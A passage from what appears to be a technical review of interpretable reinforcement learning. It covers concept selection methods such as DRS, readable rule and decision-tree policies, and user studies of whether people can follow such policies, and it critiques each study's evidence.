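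But an agent that earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step has a return of only 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so a guarantee that it will lose no more than 2,000 is useless. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is uninformative once it reaches the maximum return. For the limit to be informative, ε must be smaller than (1 − γ) / 2, which is 0.005 here. The limit is also uninformative for "divisible by 3" in the loop, where it allows a loss of 2 × 1.9 / 0.01 = 380, although the maximum return is 10 and the largest actual loss from any state is 0.9.

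When ε is 0, the limit guarantees that the agent loses nothing. For other values, a designer has to measure the loss. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that merging states more freely always lowered the return in its experiments, but the amount varied by task.

Raman and colleagues also prove that DRS finds the concepts with the smallest abstraction error if ρ = 0 and pairs count as separated in order of Q-distance. In their experiments, they set ρ to 0.75 and dropped the ordering condition, so the theorem does not cover the version they ran.

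The two versions can choose different concepts. Suppose one set of concepts fails to separate a single pair with a Q-distance of 10, and another fails to separate 20 pairs with a Q-distance of 1 each. The version in the theorem picks the second set because its worst confusion is smaller. Without the ordering condition, DRS picks the first because its total is 10 instead of 20. Raman and colleagues dropped the condition because enforcing it lowered performance in CartPole.

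### How well the selected concepts worked

Raman and colleagues tested DRS on the tasks CartPole, Pong, Boxing, MiniGrid and Glucose. In MiniGrid, the agent moves through a grid with a key and a door, and in Glucose it chooses insulin doses for a simulated patient with diabetes. DRS selected a quarter of the concepts in each bank. The table compares DRS with the best of three simpler methods: choosing concepts at random, choosing those that vary most, and choosing concepts one at a time by how well they account for differences in Q-values.

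| Task | With correct concept values | With values predicted from images |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 159% better | At least 58% better |
| Glucose | 44% better | Not tested separately |
| MiniGrid | 28% better | Best or close to it |
| Boxing | 5% better | Best or close to it |
| Pong | Poor | Best or close to it |

The percentages depend on how Raman and colleagues scaled returns from 0 to 100. For Glucose, they based the ends of the scale on the tested policies' performance. A large percentage improvement may also start from a low score. In CartPole, scores reached at most 43 with predictors that were 85% accurate, compared with 77 for three concepts predicted with 95% accuracy. The real predictors for CartPole's velocity concepts were only about 85% accurate, so measuring the concepts better might have helped as much as selecting them better.

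The MiniGrid result is easier to interpret. Three of DRS's eleven picks were for the direction the agent faces, which the two non-random alternatives left out. An agent in MiniGrid moves in the direction it faces, so two agents in the same cell may need different actions. A person listing the important objects might overlook direction.

The Pong result is puzzling because DRS did poorly with correct concept values and well with predicted ones. Raman and colleagues suggest that the selected concepts make better use of uncertainty. Leakage could also explain the result, because the policy received the predictors' outputs without rounding. A network that predicts whether the ball is above the middle likely assigns a higher probability when the ball is far above it, so its output would also roughly indicate the ball's height.

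The selected concepts did not make the policies short. Raman and colleagues trained small neural networks on them, and the one for Pong passes its 57 concepts through two layers of 256 units, with more than 80,000 weights. These experiments show which named inputs support good performance, but to follow the policy, a reader would still need a tree or another simple rule in place of the network.

### Correcting concepts while the policy runs

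Raman and colleagues also simulated a person correcting mistaken concepts by giving the policy the correct values for a random half of its concepts. In every task except CartPole, they first shortened the training so that there was more to correct. After the corrections, DRS outperformed the alternatives by 40% in CartPole, 87% in MiniGrid, 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing.

DRS was also ahead before the corrections, so these leads don't show how much the corrections helped. In CartPole, correcting half the concepts raised the DRS policy's return by 7%, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%. DRS-log sometimes did worse than DRS because it had chosen its concepts for the original error rates.

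According to a theorem in the same paper, concept sets with a lower abstraction error keep their advantage at every level of correction. The theorem assumes that a concept set that beats another at some level of accuracy also beats it at lower levels. The Pong results cast doubt on this assumption, since the methods ranked differently with predicted concepts than with correct ones.

### What DRS needs before it can start

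DRS requires the Q-values of a trained policy, so someone has to solve the task with a neural network first. The Q-values can be somewhat inaccurate. If none is off by more than 0.1 and the theorem's conditions hold, the abstraction error of the chosen set is at most 0.4 above the best possible. In MiniGrid, the selection worked even when the original policy had trained for only 100,000 steps.

A more serious problem is that the states come from ordinary play. In Pong, the opponent follows the ball so closely that a test on the opponent's height separates almost the same states as a test on the ball's. Both heights are in the bank, and nothing in DRS favors the ball's. It could therefore select the opponent's height, the shortcut that made agents fail against the lazy enemy. Also sampling states from altered games might prevent this, but Raman and colleagues did not try it.

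DRS also needs a bank that contains the right concepts. The MiniGrid bank lists the positions of the agent, the key and the door separately, so to detect whether the key is directly ahead, the policy has to combine several positions with the agent's direction. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026), a language model wrote that feature directly. Its "key ahead" feature checks for a key in the cell in front of the agent, and "door locked ahead" checks for a locked door there. The model then used such features in a policy that opens the door if it is ahead, picks up the key if it is visible, goes to the door once the agent has the key, and explores otherwise.

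### Concepts from experts and language models

The language model's features are easy to read, but its first attempt did not always work. The researchers watched each policy play, described any failure in plain English, and asked the model to correct it. This is close to the usual method of expert curation, in which people choose concepts, train a policy, look at the results and revise the list. Here the language model writes the features, but people still have to check them.

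To test whether automatic selection agrees with experts, Raman and colleagues used a collection of bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes, from which people had selected 112. A version of DRS for classification picked the same 112, but so did the simpler method that prefers the attributes that vary most. The agreement is therefore weak evidence for selecting by decision relevance in particular.

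Experts and language models usually propose concepts without checking them against the data. *Concepts from Representations* (2026), a paper on image classification, points out that such concepts may miss differences that matter in a particular dataset or may be hard for the network to detect. Its method instead breaks the network's embeddings into separate components, finds the images in which each component is strongest, and has a language model that can process images name what those images have in common. This makes the concepts easier to detect, but their names need checking.

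A designer can also use proposed concepts without relying on them. *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model to pick out the relevant objects from a description of a robot task. The policy learned to reconstruct these concepts as a side task instead of receiving them as inputs, and it earned extra reward based on the accuracy of its reconstructions. The method tolerated errors in the concepts, and a real robot arm succeeded in 80% of its attempts at one task. This is a sensible use of unreliable labels, but it is not a concept bottleneck, because the policy can use anything in the image.

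### Five concepts for a factory schedule

Expert concepts are more attractive in a field where experts have studied the problem for decades. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) applies them to job shop scheduling. Each job is a series of operations, and each operation needs a particular machine for a certain time. The goal is to finish the last job as early as possible. The paper's method, ProRL, produces short programs that choose among five rules of thumb already common in factories, such as "do the shortest operation first".

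The programs receive five concepts from earlier research instead of the times of all the operations:

- LD, the balance of the load across machines
- AM, the share of machines that are available
- AO, the share of operations that are available
- JD, the balance of remaining time across jobs
- ST, the balance of the shortest remaining operation times

One program reads:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
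    choose the job with the most work remaining
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
    choose the job with the fewest operations remaining
else:
    choose the shortest operation
```

If all five concepts are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235, and the program chooses the job with the most work remaining. If ST rises to 0.9, the first sum falls to about -0.50 and the second is about 0.60, so the program switches to the job with the fewest operations remaining. Anyone can check this, but some inputs are clearer than others. AM is 0.5 if five of ten machines are free, but a reader can't tell from the name "load balance" whether a high value means that the load is even or uneven.

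Hu and colleagues measured how much longer each schedule took than the best known one. On standard problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, ProRL's schedules were 9.14% longer on average. A neural network that chose among the same five rules averaged 16.96%, and the best single rule 19.15%. With 100 jobs and 20 machines, the averages were, in the same order, 1.02%, 7.06% and 8.31%. Neural networks that build schedules without these rules produced shorter schedules than ProRL in 13 of 16 groups of problems.

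ProRL trained a new program for each problem, with up to 10,000 attempts at that problem. Some of its advantage over a fixed rule may therefore come from searching for a good schedule for one set of jobs, and the results don't show how well a program works on a different set. Hu and colleagues also did not compare the five concepts with alternatives, and they leave automatic discovery of concepts to future work.

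### Learning the tests together with the policy

The methods described so far choose the features first and train the readable policy afterwards. *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, by Topin, Milani and colleagues, combines the two steps. Its agent starts each decision with only the possible range of each feature's value. It can take an ordinary action or, for a small penalty, check something such as whether feature x is at most 1, which narrows the range of x. After an ordinary action, the ranges reset.

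The agent's choices depend only on the answers, so those choices form a decision tree in which each question is a test and each ordinary action is a leaf. The penalty discourages the agent from asking about features that don't improve its decisions.

This can produce a different tree from distillation. In one task, the agent travels 50 units along a three-lane road. The first lane gives 10% less reward but has no potholes, while the other two have potholes that each subtract 5 points. A teacher learns to weave between the potholes, and a small tree that copies it imperfectly will hit some of them. One version of the new method instead produced trees with an average depth of about 1 and an average return of 45.4, close to the 45 an agent gets by always using the first lane. VIPER's trees, copied from a neural network, had an average return of 46.3 and an average depth of 6. Many readers would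 accept a return about one point lower for a tree with five fewer levels.

*Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) explains why this kind of learning is difficult, using a grid of four cells with the goal at the bottom right. The best small tree tests whether x is at most 1, moves right if so, and moves down otherwise. Before the agent tests x, it can't tell the four cells apart. The value of testing x, or of moving right immediately, therefore depends on which cell the agent is probably in, and that changes with the policy. The fork example has a similar problem, because the agent there also assigns one value to different situations.

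Across many training settings, ordinary Q-learning found the best tree in only 3% of runs, but it found the best policy in 50% of runs when the agent could see its position. Most of the unsuccessful runs in a related experiment ended with a tree that had no tests, so it always took the same action. Giving the learning algorithm the full state during training helped but did not make it reliable.

When they tried a task in which the next state did not depend on the agent's action, as in ordinary classification, the same algorithms consistently found the best tree. This supports their explanation that the hidden state causes the difficulty. They recommend copying a teacher or training trees with a fixed structure, like the ICCTs for driving. Learning the tests directly can work, as it did for Topin and colleagues, but a method that often fails with four cells is risky for a larger task.

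### How people simplify a task

People also leave things out when they plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that they choose what to consider by weighing its usefulness against the effort of thinking about it:

value of a simplification = return from using the resulting plan in the real task − number of details considered.

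Suppose a person loses one point for each step through a maze. An obstacle is worth considering if ignoring it would lead to a five-step detour. Considering an obstacle in an unused corner takes effort but doesn't change the route. DRS makes a similar trade-off when it searches for the most useful set of at most k concepts.

Ho and colleagues had 161 people move through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each and then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported being more aware of the obstacles the formula predicted they would consider. But someone might remember an obstacle just because it was close to the route, so the researchers ran another experiment with mazes in which some important obstacles were far from the best route. Afterwards, 78 people picked which of two obstacles had been in the maze. The formula predicted both their accuracy and their confidence, and it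 contributed more to the predictions than any of ten alternatives based on search methods and visual cues.

These experiments support choosing features for a particular task instead of describing everything on the screen. They also suggest that a single list for a whole task may contain more features than a person would use at any moment, since people considered different obstacles in each maze. A decision tree is somewhat closer to how people use features, because each path through it tests only some of them.

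However, people's simplifications differ and can be wrong. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* reports that an obstacle's position affects whether people consider it, and that this effect varies considerably between individuals. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) gives the example of a driver who plans to overtake, considers only the car in front, and could hit a car in the passing lane. A policy that uses only the features people naturally notice could be easy to read but have the same fault.

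### Which features suit which task

A designer can make a first list of features by finding two situations that call for different actions and identifying what distinguishes them. The table does this for tasks from this and earlier sections. Some policies will need more features than those listed.

| Task | Features to start with | Situations the agent could otherwise confuse |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Position and velocity | The car is at the same place but rolling left or right |
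| CartPole | Angle and angular velocity of the pole, position and velocity of the cart | The pole leans right and is falling further or swinging back |
| LunarLander | Height, velocity, angle and angular velocity | The craft is at the same height but falling slowly or fast |
| Pong | Vertical distance from ball to paddle, velocity of the ball | The ball is level with the paddle but rising or falling |
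| Skiing | Distance to the next flags, direction the skier faces | The skier is at the same place but facing left or right |
| Seaquest | Oxygen level, divers aboard, distances to enemies and divers | The same enemies are nearby, with plenty of oxygen or almost none |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Distance to each ghost along the maze, whether the ghost is edible | A ghost is 10 pixels away in the same corridor or behind a wall |
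| MiniGrid with a key and a door | Object ahead, direction the agent faces, whether it has the key | The agent is at a locked door with or without the key |
| Lane keeping | Lateral offset, heading error and curvature | The car is in the middle of the lane but pointing along the road or towards its edge |
| Motorway lane changes | Gap and closing speed for the nearest cars in each lane | A gap of 20 m is steady or shrinking quickly |
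| Insulin dosing | Glucose level and trend, recent food, insulin still active | The glucose level is the same but rising or falling |
| Job shop scheduling | Share of machines available, balance of remaining work across jobs | The same amount of work remains, spread evenly or mostly in one long job |

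## Testing whether people can follow the policy

People may not understand a policy even if its features are well chosen. User studies can test this, but they are slow and expensive, and their results apply to one group of readers and one task. Kohler and colleagues therefore measured readability by computer instead of with human readers in their 2025 comparison of policy types.

### Scoring 40,000 policies by computer

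Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000 policies from neural networks trained on 16 tasks: eight small control problems such as MountainCar and LunarLander, four simulated robots, and four Atari games with object lists as inputs. The policies belong to 15 classes: linear rules, decision trees of five sizes, trees of the same five sizes whose tests can combine features, and small neural networks of four sizes. The researchers measured each policy's run time per action as a proxy for how hard it is to follow one decision, and its size in bytes as a proxy for how hard it is to read the whole policy.

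Run time also depends on the software. In their earlier paper on INTERPRETER, which turns trees into Python programs, Kohler and colleagues timed a Pong policy. It took about 204 microseconds per action as a tree in a standard machine-learning library and about 10 as plain Python.

For the large comparison, every policy was rewritten as plain Python that performs one operation after another, with all its numbers written out. Before this, policies of the same class had almost the same scores regardless of size. Afterwards, the trees ran faster than the neural networks, but they could take up more bytes than a network with a similar number of parameters. The run times agree with earlier user studies of classifiers, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. The sizes fit Lipton's point that a compact network can be easier to read in full than a deep tree.

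Kohler and colleagues then trained a model to predict the scores from seven properties of each task. The number of inputs was the most important property for both measures, accounting for 80.87% of the total importance for run time and 35.52% for size. For size, three properties related to reward together accounted for more (48.43%). These figures come from only 16 tasks and don't show what caused the differences.

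A linear rule gets longer as inputs are added because it needs a weight for every combination of input and action, plus a constant for each action. That makes 9 numbers for MountainCar, 126 for Pong with 20 inputs and 6 actions, and 3,258 for Seaquest with 180 inputs and 18 actions. A tree can leave inputs out, but the method that builds it still has to search through them. Removing unnecessary features can therefore make a policy shorter as well as clearer.

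### What a short rule costs in performance

Some of the small policies solved Pong and some solved HalfCheetah, a running robot with 17 inputs, but none solved Seaquest. The distilled policies almost always matched their teachers in the small control problems, but did worse than them on average in the robot tasks and Atari games.

No class of policy was best in every environment. In LunarLander, a small neural network offered the best combination of return and readability by either measure, and policies could become simpler up to a point without losing return. In Pong, a tree was best, and only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that limiting a policy's complexity may help it generalise. The small networks may also have done worse in Pong because they were poorly fitted, since the teacher that played it well was itself a neural network.

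The failure in Seaquest is weaker evidence than the size of the study suggests. Only about 400 of the 40,000 policies played Atari games, or roughly seven per game and class if they were evenly spread. A better way of building trees might also have succeeded there. In Tennis, for example, INTERPRETER's programs of up to 64 nodes could not match their teacher. Kohler and colleagues then built one 32-node program for when the player is above the opponent on the screen and another for when the player is below, and joined them with a single test. The combination was almost the same size as the 64-node program but outperformed it, so the usual method, which picks one test at a time, had missed a better policy.

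A short rule therefore loses little performance in many simple tasks but sometimes loses a lot in harder ones. The policies in all 16 tasks received measured quantities or object lists, so these results don't show how much performance is lost when such features must be extracted from images. That loss can be large, as it was in Grandien and colleagues' Boxing experiment.

### The same score for named and unnamed inputs

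The main objection to both measures is that they don't depend on what the inputs mean. A tree that tests 16 unnamed numbers from a neural network gets essentially the same scores as a tree of the same size that tests the positions of named objects.

Clear names can even make the score worse. In the Python version of the MountainCar rule, position and velocity appear as `s[0]` and `s[1]`, three times each. Writing "position" and "velocity" instead would add four characters each time. The program would be easier to understand, but it would be 24 bytes longer and so count as less readable.

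The measures also do not capture whether the steps inside a policy have a clear meaning. The small network that did best in LunarLander takes physical quantities as inputs but combines them into hidden values that have no names. A reader could do all the arithmetic without knowing what these values represent.

Kohler and colleagues support their measures with a test of formal verification, in which a solver proves that a policy never does a certain thing. For neural networks, the time this took fell exponentially as the readability scores improved. They used 500 random queries per task to check whether any state in some range leads to an action in some range. A solver could handle such queries just as quickly if the inputs were 16 unnamed numbers, but nobody would know how to write a useful safety requirement with them. For example, an engineer who wants to prove that a lander close to the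 ground never pushes itself downward needs an input for height.

### Four abilities that studies can test

A study with people can measure the effect of names, but the result depends on what it asks them to do. Here are four possible questions about a Pong policy:

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Tracing the rule | Which action does the tree choose for these input values? |
| Predicting behaviour | The ball is about to bounce off the top wall. Which way will the paddle move? |
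| Finding a fault | Will the policy still work if the opponent stands still? |
| Trusting the agent | How far would you rely on this policy? |

Someone can be good at tracing a policy and bad at predicting its behaviour from a picture of the game, because tracing requires only the printed rule and the input values, while predicting also requires knowing how the inputs relate to the picture. Trust is separate from both skills, because a reader can trust a policy that has a serious fault.

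### Nineteen experts rate four Pong policies

To evaluate INTERPRETER, Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to compare four policies for Pong:

- INSIGHT computes four polynomials from the positions of the ball and both paddles over the last four frames, then combines them into a score for each action.
- A SCoBot uses long lists of rules about distances, speeds and trajectories.
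- NUDGE uses nine weighted logic rules, such as "move down if the paddle is above the ball and the ball is going right".
- INTERPRETER uses the short Python program with six tests that an earlier section of this report prints.

Participants rated each policy from 0 to 10 on whether they could tell which inputs mattered, whether they could follow how the policy used them, whether they trusted it, and whether they could correct it. INTERPRETER had the highest ratings on all four.

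These responses are first impressions, since the form told participants that they did not have to read the policies carefully. Nobody checked whether participants could work out which action a policy would take. The form also required their names, which may have made some of them more polite.

The result also doesn't show which features are clearest, because the four policies all use named objects but differ in the relations they use, their length and the form of their rules. NUDGE's conditions are closer to ordinary speech than INTERPRETER's differences between coordinates, yet NUDGE came second. Its readers had to combine weighted rules, while readers of INTERPRETER's policy could follow a single path.

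The action names also differed. INTERPRETER's original program returns "LEFT" and "RIGHT", the game's joystick names for down and up. The researchers changed these to "DOWN" and "UP" for the study but left the joystick names in the SCoBot's rules, with a note explaining them. This probably made only a small difference, but it favoured INTERPRETER, their own method.

Participants rated their trust in a policy by whether they could check that it "selects the correct action for the correct reasons". The program they trusted most tests the opponent's height, the shortcut that Kohler and colleagues later edited out. Some participants may have noticed this test, but they were not asked to look for faults.

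Greydanus and colleagues' heatmap study came closer to testing this ability, but its participants were looking at images and not reading a rule.

### Fifty people trace a tree with unnamed inputs

In the ReShap study, Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and four sets of feature values, and asked which action the tree would output for each set. They recorded the answers and response times, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

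In the second question, feature 12 is 6,892.513, feature 4 is 765.015, and feature 2 is 6,187.522. All three values are below the thresholds in the tree that Qian and Zhao published in 2025, so the answer is action 7.

The study probably used that earlier tree, not one made by ReShap. The path printed for the ReShap tree tests features 13, 7 and 11 instead, and its feature values are mostly below 30, while those in the questions run into the thousands. The earlier paper describes a study with the same design and 30 participants, all trained in reinforcement learning.

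Qian and colleagues present accuracy, response times and trust ratings in charts and give no averages in the text. They conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust. But participants traced only one tree, so their accuracy and response times can't be compared with those for a tree with named features. Even perfect accuracy would show only that people can compare numbers with thresholds, not that they could predict the agent's next move from the screen, because nobody knows which values of features 2, 4 and 12 a given screen produces.

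The trust rating is hard to interpret for a similar reason. A participant who has traced four decisions knows that the tree is easy to use, but not whether it avoids ghosts. In another task of the study, people watch clips of the original agent and a readable policy and rate their trust in each. These ratings may depend more on how well the agent plays than on whether people understand it.

### Explanations that helped people play

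Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, tested concepts as reasons for individual moves. A trained agent showed people how to play Connect 4, in which players drop tokens into columns and try to line up four. It might recommend column 4 because a token there occupies the centre and makes three in a row. The 75 participants played three scored games before this session and three after it. They were in five groups, which received different information:

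- nothing about the agent's next move
- only the move
- the move and its estimated value compared with the alternatives
- the move and the correct concepts
- the move and concepts chosen by a trained model

People who received the model's concepts improved significantly more than those who received nothing, the values, or only the move. They improved about as much as those who received correct concepts, even though 13.9% of the model's explanations were wrong.

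A second study with 105 participants used LunarLander, where concepts alone were not enough. The full explanations could give four reasons for firing an engine: moving towards the centre, slowing down, reducing tilt and saving fuel. Das and colleagues shortened these explanations in two ways. They removed reasons that were not important at that moment, for example leaving out position unless the lander was far enough from the centre. They also combined repeated explanations into one, such as "for the next four steps, alternate the left and right engines to reduce tilt". Only the group whose explanations were shortened in both ways improved significantly more than the group that received no information, and it also improved significantly more than the group with full explanations.

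Each of the seven groups had only about 15 people, so the study could have missed smaller benefits. Still, it suggests that readers need to see only a few relevant concepts at a time, even when every concept has a clear name. A decision tree with short paths can provide this, but a linear rule cannot because it uses every feature in every decision.

Neither study tested whether people understood the agent. Participants' scores measured their own play, and people can get better at Connect 4 without being able to predict what a particular agent will do. The explanations came from rules that Das and colleagues wrote to recognise concepts in the game, such as a move that blocks the opponent from winning, and not from the agent's decision process. An explanation will therefore mention a block even if the agent's neural network chose the move for some other reason.

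### Changing only the features

None of these studies keeps the rule the same and changes only its features, which would be the most direct test of whether meaningful features make a policy easier to understand. The comparison between values and concepts in Connect 4 comes closest, because both groups saw the agent's move and only the reason given for it differed. But the two reasons also contained different information, and neither was a complete policy.

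Two equivalent linear rules for MountainCar are almost ideal for such a test. One takes velocity as an input and the other takes the previous position instead, but their run times and sizes are nearly identical. A researcher could give each rule to a different group and ask whether moving right faster makes the car more or less likely to push left. Readers given the velocity rule can answer by comparing the velocity weights of the three actions, while those given the other rule first have to realise that a higher speed means a larger gap between the two positions.

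To test the effect of feature names alone, researchers could give one group the LunarLander tree with names such as "vertical velocity" and another group the same tree with the names replaced by F1 to F8. Both groups should trace the tree about equally well, since the numbers and thresholds are the same. If names matter as much as expected, only the group with names should be able to predict from a picture that a fast-falling craft will fire its main engine.

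Even without its name, F4 would still be a simple physical quantity, and an observant reader might guess which one, so removing names is not quite the same as using an embedding. A third test could therefore compare two trees of equal size for the same game, one with object positions as inputs and the other with numbers from a neural network. The two trees should also play about equally well, or people's answers might reflect the difference in skill.

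### Language models as readers

Language models could take such tests quickly and cheaply. In 2024, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis proposed having a language model explain a policy written as a program. Kohler and colleagues describe the readability score as the model's perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a piece of text. They object that this is too slow for large experiments, but at ten seconds per policy, scoring 40,000 policies would take less than five days, even one at a time.

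A more serious problem is that the language model may already have information about the game. INSIGHT uses a language model to explain its polynomials, and Kohler and colleagues suspect that the explanations come more from this information than from the equations. For example, a model trained on text about Pong can generate the explanation that the paddle follows the ball without using the policy. One way to check is to swap "up" and "down" in the program, which makes the paddle do the opposite. If the explanation stays the same, it is based on Pong in general rather than on this program.

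Unnamed features make this kind of guessing harder. Qian and colleagues told their language model that the game was Ms. Pac-Man and asked for a reason that fits the game. The model rightly didn't invent one. Its answer only restated the thresholds and added that about 99.7% of the training examples at the end of the path had the same action.

Language models also differ from people in how much they can read. A capable model may be able to trace the 9,757-node tree for Bastani and colleagues' running robot, which no person would read in full. Before using a model's score in place of a user study, researchers would need to show that the same policies are difficult for the model and for human readers.
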